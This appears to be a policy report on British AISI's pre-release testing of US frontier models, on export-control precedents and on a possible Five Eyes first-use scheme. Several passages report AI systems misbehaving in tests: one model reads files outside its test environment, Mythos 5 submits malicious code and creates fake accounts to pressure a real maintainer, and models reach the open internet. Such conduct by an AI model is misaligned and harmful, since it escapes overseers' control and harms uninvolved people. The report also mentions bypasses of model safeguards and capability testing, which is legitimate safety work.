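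This is Axios' reading of the administration's conduct, published two days after the June controls ended. No published policy sets out what an ally must contribute. The record so far also suggests that useful work is not enough, since AISI helped with testing and still received no exception in June. A government that offered more help today could not know how much priority it would get in return, or whether it would lose that priority under the next restriction.

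## Whether British testers see new models before release

AI companies have let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release since soon after the government founded it in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them. The White House reportedly dropped that request in October. AISI has since tested both companies' newest models. It fairly clearly began testing Anthropic's before release, but it is less clear whether it did so with OpenAI's.

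### What Britain gains from early testing

By testing models early, a government can learn what attackers may soon be able to do. In April, AISI had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The model finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it, according to TNW.

Results like this have led AISI to revise its forecasts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Capabilities would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, so a government that planned on the November estimate would have prepared too slowly.

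The April test was unrealistic in one important way, because it did not penalise the model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it planned to build harder tests. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company network whose design went through a security review and which has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

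AISI published those results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model with its safeguards on. British officials may have known earlier, but British companies got the warning only then.

Testers can also get a developer to change a model before launch. The best-documented recent example comes from SecureBio, a private biosecurity group. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused to help evade screening when testers switched off its usual separate filters. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would probably not have reached the public directly, but the fix added a second layer of protection.

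AISI does similar work with developers. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that safeguards are improving but that testers could still get past them in every system they had examined.

Testing before release gives a country little time to prepare. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before release. It had preliminary findings after four days, but delivered its final report four days before the launch. On a similar schedule, AISI could give British cyber officials two or three weeks to draft advice and find the most exposed systems, but that isn't long enough to replace old software in a hospital.

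Permission to test a model does not cover using it for cyber defence. In October, the British government also planned to use frontier AI to protect Whitehall departments from cyberattacks, according to Butcher. To do this, the departments would have to buy a public model or get approval as defenders, for example through the Anthropic programme that replaced Glasswing.

### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

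AISI relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the September dispute that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching there late or not at all.

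CAISI, the US equivalent, also relies on agreements with companies. It has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release since 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access too. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the priorities in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

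Under these agreements, CAISI assesses what the models can do and helps improve their security. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Congress had not written the centre into law, so a later administration could close or reorganise it, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it renamed the Biden-era AI Safety Institute.

Both institutes formally depend on developers' goodwill, but refusing CAISI is riskier for a developer because CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, can restrict the developer's exports, as it did in June. Britain has no comparable power over an American company. It can offer useful test results and object if a developer refuses access.

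### How AISI lost access in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported the omission and said that comparable US organisations had received the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access. An outside partner did help Anthropic with testing and, according to the model's system card, saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

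The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, supports the claim about testing. It has sections on two AISI evaluations, one of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and one of how well people can monitor it.

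The dispute widened three weeks later. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly understood the request to cover Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched on 22 September. Trump met Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations on the day of the launches.

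There is fairly good evidence that the request was made. A senior administration official defended it to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies declined to comment.

The new models were already out, so AISI could presumably use the ordinary versions like any other customer. That would not have replaced early testing, because it would have come too late to influence the launch and because a tester needs the developer's help to run a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did in Zero Energy.

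The American official also said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Earlier releases make this doubtful. AISI helped to test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch in June, and it tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before the request became public. The statement could still be true if US agencies finished with both models before AISI started, but no public account gives the order.

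On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so The Telegraph's report was initially the only source for the reversal. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and listed Google DeepMind among the companies concerned.

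The reported reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. Britain therefore returned to the voluntary arrangement it had before September, with no published promise that the White House would not repeat its request.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left AISI out. British officials suspected that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration, according to the Financial Times. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, and Kommersant gives a similar account.

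The dates make this uncertain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before anyone reported the White House request. Officials could have made the request privately in August, but that wouldn't by itself explain why OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at almost the same time. Perhaps officials approached Anthropic first, or US agencies had already cleared OpenAI's model.

Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence that Washington had some influence. The company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. Claims Journal reported in May that the White House had also opposed an earlier Anthropic plan to expand access to Mythos. However, the announcement concerns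 who could use the model after launch, and a company could restrict its customers while still letting a foreign government test the model.

Anthropic may also have acted without a specific instruction. After the June shutdown, it had good reason to avoid annoying Washington. Concern about AISI's security is another possible reason, because the institute had a serious incident with Mythos 5 in July, though neither TNW nor ITPro connects that incident with the exclusion. A White House request is the most plausible explanation, but nobody has published one that predates 1 September.

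### Whether AISI tested the November models

TNW had proposed judging whether the exclusion was a one-off by whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI almost certainly did get Claude Mythos 5.2 before it came out on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the model's system card, lists "UK AISI Testing" as section 6.5.7. The review appeared two days after the launch, so AISI would have had very little time to do the work after release.

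That section is in the part of the card on alignment, so it shows that AISI examined how the model behaves, but not that AISI also tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which matters more to British defenders.

AISI confirms on its page that it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, including for cyberattacks and with the safeguards off. It does not date the tests, so it could have run them before OpenAI released the model on 17 November, after the release, or both.

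| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Almost certainly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | AISI tested it, but the timing is unclear |

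The November results are consistent with the reported reversal, but they do not show whether AISI now starts testing at the same time as the US agencies or must wait for them to finish.

### US-first or parallel testing

The administration's simplest argument for going first is that the developers are American companies. That gives the US government legal authority over them, but it doesn't show that a simultaneous British test would do any harm. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, explained the American view more fully. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

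Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. His argument is about what Washington could demand in return and is irrelevant to who should test a model.

The White House wants to secure US systems first, which is a better reason to delay a model's release to thousands of foreign users than to keep it from AISI, a single government laboratory. AISI would endanger American systems only if the model or AISI's findings leaked, or if the model escaped from a test.

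In July, in something close to an escape, models in AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The institute found no real-world harm, but it called the incident serious and has since tightened its test environments and monitoring.

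This is the strongest practical argument against adding more testers, but it applies to American testing too. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be closed. A shared security standard for everyone who tests these models would address the danger more directly than a rule based on nationality.

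Each tester who receives a model's weights holds another copy that could be stolen, so a defender of US-first testing could also argue for having fewer testers. Hosted access creates no extra copy, so the argument doesn't apply to testers who use it. The developers' own copies may be easier to steal anyway. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

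US-first testing also makes clear whose judgement decides the launch, which the developer needs to know if American testers consider a model safe and British testers do not. Parallel testing can make this clear too, because AISI has no power to block an American release. AISI can report a problem to the developer and CAISI, and they can decide what to do.

AISI's expertise is part of the case for parallel testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. CAISI has had a less settled year. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lost his job as director within days of starting, and Chris Fall replaced him.

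A second team is also useful because different testers try different things. SecureBio's discovery shows that one outside group can find a weakness in time for the developer to fix it. A team independent of Washington is especially useful when the US government is in a legal dispute with the company whose model it is testing, as it has been with Anthropic. But extra testers may not find every weakness, as Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards showed.

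Delay is easier to estimate. If US agencies used their full 30-day review and AISI then needed as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, the two stages would take about 52 days. If they ran at the same time, they could finish in 30. A developer is unlikely to delay a launch by three more weeks for British testing, so if US agencies test first, AISI might not finish until after the model is released.

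On balance, parallel testing looks better, provided that AISI meets the same security requirements as the American testers. But if early tests uncover a specific flaw in US government systems, American officials could reasonably keep the details, and perhaps the model, to themselves until they have fixed it. The September request, as officials described it, was much broader because it applied to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone had found such a flaw.

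## Legal precedents for treating allies differently

US export law has no category for the Five Eyes, but several rules already give favoured countries easier access to sensitive technology. Officials drafting an allied scheme for AI models would probably borrow from these rules. The country lists differ from rule to rule. New Zealand is on the main lists for dual-use technology (civilian technology with military uses), but it has no exemption like those that let American firms send many weapons to Canada, Australia and Britain without a licence.

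These rules all excuse exporters from applying for a licence. None requires an American company to supply anything or sets a deadline for supplying an ally. Copying one unchanged might remove an obstacle like the one Commerce created in June 2026, but it would not give allies a first-use right.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which never took full effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and added the first US export control on AI model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a note by the law firm Steptoe.

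The weights control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations whose developers had not published the weights ("closed" models). BIS used computing power as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Because the threshold was public, an allied government could have estimated which models were above it, which it cannot do with the classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order. But training computation does not measure a model's safeguards. The rule would have treated Mythos 5 and Fable 5 alike because they share an underlying model.

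Exporting these weights anywhere required a licence, with an exception for organisations based in the United States or 18 other places: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 11 other European countries. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to stop technology leaking to unapproved users and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not list intelligence ties as a criterion.

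Where an organisation had its headquarters mattered more than where it kept the weights. A British bank could have stored them in Brazil, but the British subsidiary of a Brazilian bank could not have used the exception. Applicants based outside the favoured group faced a presumption of denial, as did anyone seeking to re-export the weights to them. The rule required chip buyers to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders. It required no such certificate for weights, relying instead on security standards for the place where they were stored.

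BIS also exempted permanent employees of any nationality from the deemed export rule if they worked for companies based in the favoured group. In June 2026, by contrast, Commerce barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule put "no new restrictions" on using models through applications or APIs. The Bureau wanted people around the world to keep using the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places. Under this rule, the British customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 would have kept it. The rule is therefore a useful precedent for an ally that wants to hold weights, but of little use to one that only wants hosted access sooner.

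For chips, the rule also created tiers based on time. Approved data centres in less favoured countries could build clusters about 12 months behind the size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. This lag is the nearest thing in the rules to a fixed head start for close allies. A country outside the top group could get up to double its national chip allowance if its government gave Washington security assurances.

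The control on weights would have loosened over time, because it exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Each strong open release would have raised that threshold, ending the favoured group's advantage for the models below it. The release of the Chinese open model Kimi K3 might have exempted several American models in this way.

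On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations. The diplomatic concern is understandable, because the favoured group left out NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and Greece. A tier for the Five Eyes alone would also leave out Japan, France and Germany.

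On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the old rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that the rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips is still in the regulations, although BIS enforces it only for certain destinations and companies. Many allies therefore rely on BIS guidance to get these chips without a licence, and the bureau could change that guidance without amending the regulations.

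### Strategic Trade Authorization

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a US licence exception dating from 2011, lets exporters send many dual-use items and some military ones to friendly countries without a licence for each transaction. Its broadest version covers Country Group A:5, which includes the other four Five Eyes members. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* also lists more than 25 other countries in the group, including India, Türkiye and Argentina.

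The list of countries eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) license exception is far too broad to single out the Five Eyes. It also differs from the Diffusion Rule's top group. India qualifies for the full version of STA but was not in the top group, while Taiwan was in the top group but qualifies only for a narrower version of STA.

STA excludes some technology even for the closest allies. The eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* excludes equipment for covert listening, nearly all missile technology, and certain sensors and engine technology. It also excludes encryption, which has a separate licence exception.

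For certain complete military vehicles, ships and aircraft, the Commerce, Defense and State departments must first agree that the item is eligible. They consider whether it gives the United States a "critical military or intelligence advantage" and whether countries outside the circle of close allies can already get it. Applied to AI, that test would work against first use. A new model would be most likely to fail it in its first months, when early access is worth most, and more likely to pass once a Chinese laboratory had something similar and the head start was over.

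The paperwork is fairly light. Before shipping, the exporter gives the recipient the item's classification number and normally obtains a signed statement in which the recipient promises not to send the item to a prohibited user or destination and to show its records to the US government on request. Governments in Country Group A:5 do not have to sign, so an allied ministry has less paperwork than its contractors. The exporter must log physical shipments but not electronic ones.

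A recipient that passes the item on under STA must get the same statement from the next recipient. Failing to do so is a violation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely checks, according to its set of answers for exporters, *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014). A company that releases source code or technology to a foreign national within one country must instead give written notice of the limits on further disclosure.

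STA covers exports, re-exports, transfers within a country, and releases of source code and technology. On the usual reading of the regulations, sending prompts to a hosted model involves none of these, so hosted use needs no exception. If Commerce again treated hosted use as an export, STA could in principle cover it. STA probably would not have helped in June, however, because according to the eCFR it cannot override licence requirements based on the end user or end use, and Lutnick's "is informed" letter relied partly on a regulation of that kind.

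### The approved-user list for the Emirates

In July 2026, BIS combined a country tier with a list of approved users. It added the United Arab Emirates to Country Group A:5 but limited STA there to transactions in which the final recipient and every end user are on a new list. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, qualify, but state-owned companies and government contractors do not automatically.

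The list also gives two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, licence-free access to advanced chips, but they cannot use STA. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, can use both arrangements for their operations in the Emirates. Other organisations can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

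Morgan Lewis expects Washington to use the rule as a template for other Gulf states and strategic partners. The rule would suit restricted models better than a country list alone, because American companies and officials already approve users one organisation at a time. Its deadline would also help, because Anthropic's published terms set no target time for decisions on the company's top tier, where the US government takes part in the review.

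The exclusion of contractors would be a serious problem for allied governments that hire private firms to defend their networks, unless those firms applied separately. The approvals also do not protect against a repeat of June because, like STA, they do not override end-user and end-use controls.

For cybersecurity tools, an exception in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) instead makes allowances for a "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user", for disclosing vulnerabilities and for responding to incidents. The exporter loses the exception if it has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Anthropic's access tiers make a similar distinction. For AI models that find software flaws, the user's purpose is arguably a better test than nationality, although it is harder for officials to verify.

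### The exemptions for Canada, Australia and Britain

Weapons come under the State Department's arms export rules, ITAR, which are generally stricter than Commerce's. Canada has long had an exemption that lets American exporters send many but not all defence items without a licence if the end user is a Canadian federal or provincial authority, or a company or person registered with the Canadian government for this purpose. The items must be for use in Canada or return to the United States. For significant military equipment, the exporter must also obtain written assurances about use and onward transfer.

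An exporter needs a licence before sending an item to Canada if it knows the item will go to an unregistered user or on to a third country, even as part of another product. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw lets the original American exporter approve some later transfers on the US government's behalf by confirming them in writing. But if sending the item directly to the new user would have required a licence, the request must go through the ordinary State Department process.

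Australia and Britain got their current exemption in 2024 under AUKUS, their defence technology pact with the United States. eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* allows licence-free trade in defence goods and services among three kinds of participant:

- American companies and individuals registered with the State Department
- national government departments and agencies of the three countries
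- companies and other bodies approved as "Authorized Users"

An Australian or British company does not qualify just because its country belongs to AUKUS. The activity must also take place within the physical territory of one of the three member countries, so a transfer to a British agency's server in Ireland would not qualify.

The exemption does not cover items on an Excluded Technology List or transfers above set values. Each transfer must carry a written statement of its destination and end user. A separate allowance covers re-exports that support the three countries' armed forces on site, but only for companies under contract and working with or alongside those forces. Classified items also remain subject to each country's security rules. A Federal Register (2024) notice describes a related proposal to let Australian and British citizens with a second nationality receive classified items,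 which suggests that nationality can cause difficulties even between very close allies.

This exemption covers services as well as goods, so it fits the use of a hosted model better than STA does. It would apply only if the State Department classed the model, or the help it provides, as a defence article or service. There is no public sign that the department has done this for general-purpose models. Classing a model this way would also place it under arms export rules for everyone else, so a New Zealand agency could need a licence it does not need now.

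The AUKUS exemption implements a provision that Congress added to the Arms Export Control Act, according to a December 2025 Federal Register notice. That gives it a firmer basis than the Diffusion Rule, which the next administration stopped enforcing within four months. Extending the exemption to Canada or New Zealand would therefore probably require an act of Congress.

New Zealand has no comparable exemption. The section headings in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) name Canada, Australia, Britain, Japan, Sweden and NATO for various kinds of special treatment under the arms rules, but not New Zealand.

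### The definition that names all five countries

US law contains one list that matches the Five Eyes exactly. The statutory definition of the "national technology and industrial base" covers research, production, services and information technology work in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Congress added New Zealand in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. The definition guides the Pentagon's industrial planning and some of its purchasing, but does not waive any export licence requirement.

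| Rule | Five Eyes allies included | Other countries included | Hosted use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (not enforced against allies) | All four | 14 | No new restrictions for anyone |
| Strategic Trade Authorization | All four | More than 25 | Relevant only if Commerce treats it as an export |
| Canadian exemption | Canada | None | Relevant only if the State Department brings it under the arms rules |
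| AUKUS exemption | Australia and Britain | None | Relevant only if the State Department brings it under the arms rules |
| National technology and industrial base | All four | None | No effect on export licences |

A drafter who wanted a Five Eyes tier could refer to this definition or list the countries. Referring to the definition would be tidy, but it would tie access to a list that Congress maintains for other reasons. If Congress added Japan to help with weapons production, Japan would also join the AI scheme, even if no one had considered how it would secure the models. Listing the countries would avoid that and make the choice explicit.

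The definition also depends on where work takes place, not on who owns the company or how well it protects technology. A Chinese-owned laboratory in Auckland might fall within it. The Diffusion Rule addressed ownership through the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters, while the AUKUS and Emirati rules use approved lists. An AI scheme would need at least one of these checks as well as a list of countries.

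The scheme would also have to cover hosted use explicitly. Most of the precedents deal with sending something to a recipient, but allied users mainly need permission to keep using a service that runs on someone else's computers. If the scheme copied the usual wording about exports and transfers, it might protect an ally's right to receive model weights, which the ally would not be given anyway, and leave its hosted access as uncertain as before.

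### Keeping the best version at home

The United States sometimes keeps its best weapons for itself, or considers selling allies a reduced version, as it did with the F-22 fighter. In the defence appropriations act for fiscal 1998, Congress barred the use of the act's funds to approve F-22 sales to any foreign government, and it renewed the ban in later years. Australia and Japan showed interest in the F-22. In the act for fiscal 2010, Congress allowed the Pentagon to study an export version that would protect sensitive technology, but nobody built one. F-22 production ended in 2011, and Australia bought the F-35 instead.

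A foreign customer who can use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5 has a reduced version of the same product, much like the buyer of an export aircraft, but the reduction is easier to undo. The aircraft's manufacturer leaves parts out, whereas Fable's safeguards restrict a model that still has the full capability, which is why Amazon's bypass alarmed officials in June. To make a true export version, a developer would have to train a model without the dangerous skills. That might be difficult, because the same skills help defenders find and repair flaws.

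Delay also hurts an ally more with software than with fighter jets. The F-22 was still one of the world's best fighters two decades after it entered service, so an ally that bought one ten years late would have had a formidable aircraft. Anthropic expected competitors to catch up with Mythos within a year, so an ally that waited that long would have lost the benefit of early access.

The risk of losing control of the technology depends on what the ally receives. Copying a stolen fighter takes years and a large industry, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this ease of copying as a reason for its strict licensing policy in 2025, arguing that even one diversion could be extremely dangerous. With hosted access, the developer can cut off a user within minutes, which an arms exporter cannot do with an aircraft it has delivered.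 The arms precedent therefore supports caution about giving allies weights, but only weakly supports denying them hosted access.

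## How a Five Eyes first-use scheme could work, step by step

No government or company has published a Five Eyes first-use scheme, so this section describes how a hypothetical one could be designed. Parts taken from published proposals are credited by author, and the rest are suggestions.

Most of the borrowed parts come from think tanks. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) sets out how Australia could negotiate access to American models on the same terms as Americans. The United States Studies Centre's commentary *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* argues for giving trusted US allies priority access. As an alternative, it suggests tiers in which only national security agencies and vetted defenders get the more powerful models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, proposes letting trusted defenders of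 critical infrastructure use new frontier models before the public.

None of these proposals would reserve early access for the Five Eyes. Merchant asks for parity with Americans, which is less than a right to first access, and Sexton does not say whether the defenders in his proposal could be foreign.

### The event that triggers the right

The scheme needs a clear starting event, because every later deadline runs from it. The obvious candidate is the NSA director's decision that a model is a covered frontier model, but the threshold is classified, so an ally would not know about the decision unless someone told it. The decision could also come too early, because the June order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, perhaps months before anyone could use it.

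A better trigger is the day the developer gives the US government a finished model to review. The government would have to notify the allies that day, and could use the secure channels the NSA already has to its counterparts. The scheme should also cover models that developers restrict on their own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before the order existed. For those, the trigger could be the day any outside organisation begins using the model for its own work.

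A developer could still avoid both triggers by skipping the voluntary review and launching straight to the public. Sexton would make review mandatory. Rasser (2026) would too, and proposes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress create an AI security agency to review each frontier model for 30 days before release. RUSI asks only for published criteria on what triggers a review. The five security ministers discussed such criteria in Sydney in August, a first step toward a shared list.

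### The legal instrument

The US government would have to promise not to block allied access, and the developer would have to promise to supply the model. Existing export exemptions cover only the government's part.

Merchant proposes agreements with the US government, the AI companies, and the data-centre companies that run the models. For the government agreement, she would use the Technology Prosperity Deal that Australia and the United States have agreed to develop. The deal would exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models on the same basis as AUKUS, under which Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own. She wants the deal kept separate from other trade issues, because Washington tied its similar deal with Britain to progress on unrelated ones, which allowed it to suspend that deal as a punishment.

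Merchant proposes memoranda of understanding with the companies. A non-binding memorandum, like the one Australia has with Anthropic, would be too weak to secure a first-use right. A supply contract with a delivery date would be stronger, but it would probably excuse the company if the US government made delivery illegal, so an ally would need both the contract and the exemption.

The Commerce Department would have to issue the exemption itself, because a promise from the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security would not stop Commerce from sending another letter like the one in June. BGR points out that the signed June order added the commerce secretary to the consultation chain in the May draft.

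Congress could bind all these agencies at once and place a duty on companies too, but it has not passed even a much smaller measure. A Senate bill to set up a Five Eyes working group on AI is now defunct, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Five AIs Act 2024*, 2024). A Commerce regulation combined with company contracts looks more achievable, though a later administration could undo the regulation.

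### Criteria for countries

Countries could qualify on security, export-control alignment and reciprocity.

Security means the country can protect the model, the flaws it finds and anything the American reviewers share. Evidence could include cleared staff, a classified link to the NSA, and laws that make infrastructure operators report breaches. Merchant argues Australia does well here. It imposes legal duties on data-centre operators, including incident reporting, while American security expectations are largely voluntary. The five countries also compare practices through a forum called Critical 5.

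To assess export-control alignment, a reviewer would check whether the country can stop and punish someone who passes access to, say, a Russian military user. The AUKUS certification is good evidence about Australia and Britain, but it concerns defence trade. The reviewer would still have to check whether Australian law covers someone who shares a login to a hosted model, since no goods or technical files change hands.

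Reciprocity covers what the ally gives in return, such as test results, reports of flaws in American software, and similar American access to the ally's own restricted technology. Britain can most easily make the case that it has enough to offer. Merchant puts AISI's annual budget at £66 million, compared with C$10 million for Canada's institute and A$7.5 million for Australia's. Rasser reports that CAISI, the American equivalent, has roughly 30 staff and has received a total of about $30 million since 2024. On those figures, the Americans would gain a lot from British testing.

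Merchant would also have Australia use its minerals as leverage. She projects that in 2030, Australian-owned or Australian-sourced production will account for about 68% of the supply from outside China of processed neodymium and praseodymium, two metals used in magnets. That may well help Australia get a deal, but mineral exports are a poor criterion for a security scheme because they don't show how safely a country would use a model.

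Another approach is to certify countries based on their AI laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify states' AI regulation, and that only certified states be able to import advanced chips. A similar certificate could make a country eligible for early access to models. Creating the agency would take years, so this approach would come too late for the next few models.

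### Whether Five Eyes membership is a good test

Five Eyes membership is a fairly good sign of security because the members already handle each other's secrets. Merchant argues that no amount of spending on technical capacity could reproduce the trust between them. An American official could warn an ally about an unpatched flaw through existing classified channels.

Five Eyes membership is a weaker guide to a country's treatment under US export controls. Australia, Britain and Canada have broad exemptions from US arms licensing, but New Zealand does not. The AI Diffusion Rule placed Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands in its top group alongside the Five Eyes.

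Five Eyes membership is a poor guide to which countries maintain technology that others depend on. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Siemens of Germany makes controllers that run factories and power stations around the world. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies dominate supply of several chipmaking chemicals. New Zealand, which is a member, maintains nothing on this scale.

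This matters to the five countries' own defence. If a Canadian power company uses its early access to find a flaw in a Siemens controller, only Siemens can properly fix it. If the scheme excluded Siemens, it would have to rely on bug reports from customers and couldn't use the model to search its own code first.

Rasser offers some support for a wider group, because he chooses members by what each country could contribute. He would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan to the international network of AI testing bodies because they are important in semiconductors and increasingly strong in AI. But he is discussing shared evaluation rather than early use, and some of those countries might do badly on export-control alignment.

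The five countries could reasonably be the initial group for sharing classified findings, because they already have channels for this. For access to the model itself, Five Eyes membership should count at most as evidence about a country's security, and other countries should be able to qualify on the same three criteria.

### Criteria for organisations

To qualify, an organisation should be able to keep the model secure and should run systems that many others depend on. The vetting could reuse checks that companies already make, such as those on legal identity, login security and authority over the systems that the organisation wants to test. A first-use scheme would add a check on ownership, because a subsidiary in Auckland could be controlled by a parent company in a country that the US government does not trust.

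A share of the national population would measure dependence more fairly than an absolute number like the one Anthropic gave for Glasswing. If the threshold were a tenth, a New Zealand operator would need to serve about half a million people and a British one about seven million. Software makers would need a different measure, since their users may be abroad.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, divides potential recipients into types, including "keystone defenders" and "low-maturity critical actors". A major security company would plausibly belong to the first type and a rural hospital to the second. The hospital may have nobody who could use the model safely or fix the flaws it found, so it would do better to let a vetted security company run the model on its behalf.

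Banks are likely applicants. In June, G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, according to techpartner.news. A large clearing bank would probably pass the dependence test easily, while a small investment firm would not, even if its security were better.

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. In one workable arrangement, each allied government would nominate organisations, the developer would verify them, and the United States would have 30 days to object, the same limit that Commerce has for new applicants under its Emirati rule. All of this would have to happen before a model arrives, because two weeks of vetting after access opened would use up nearly half of a 30-day lead.

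### Permitted uses

Early access is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws, so the scheme should rank uses by how directly they help with that. Finding and fixing flaws in one's own code ranks first. Authorised attacks on one's own network rank second, because they show which flaws matter. Office work and commercial product development help little and can wait for general release.

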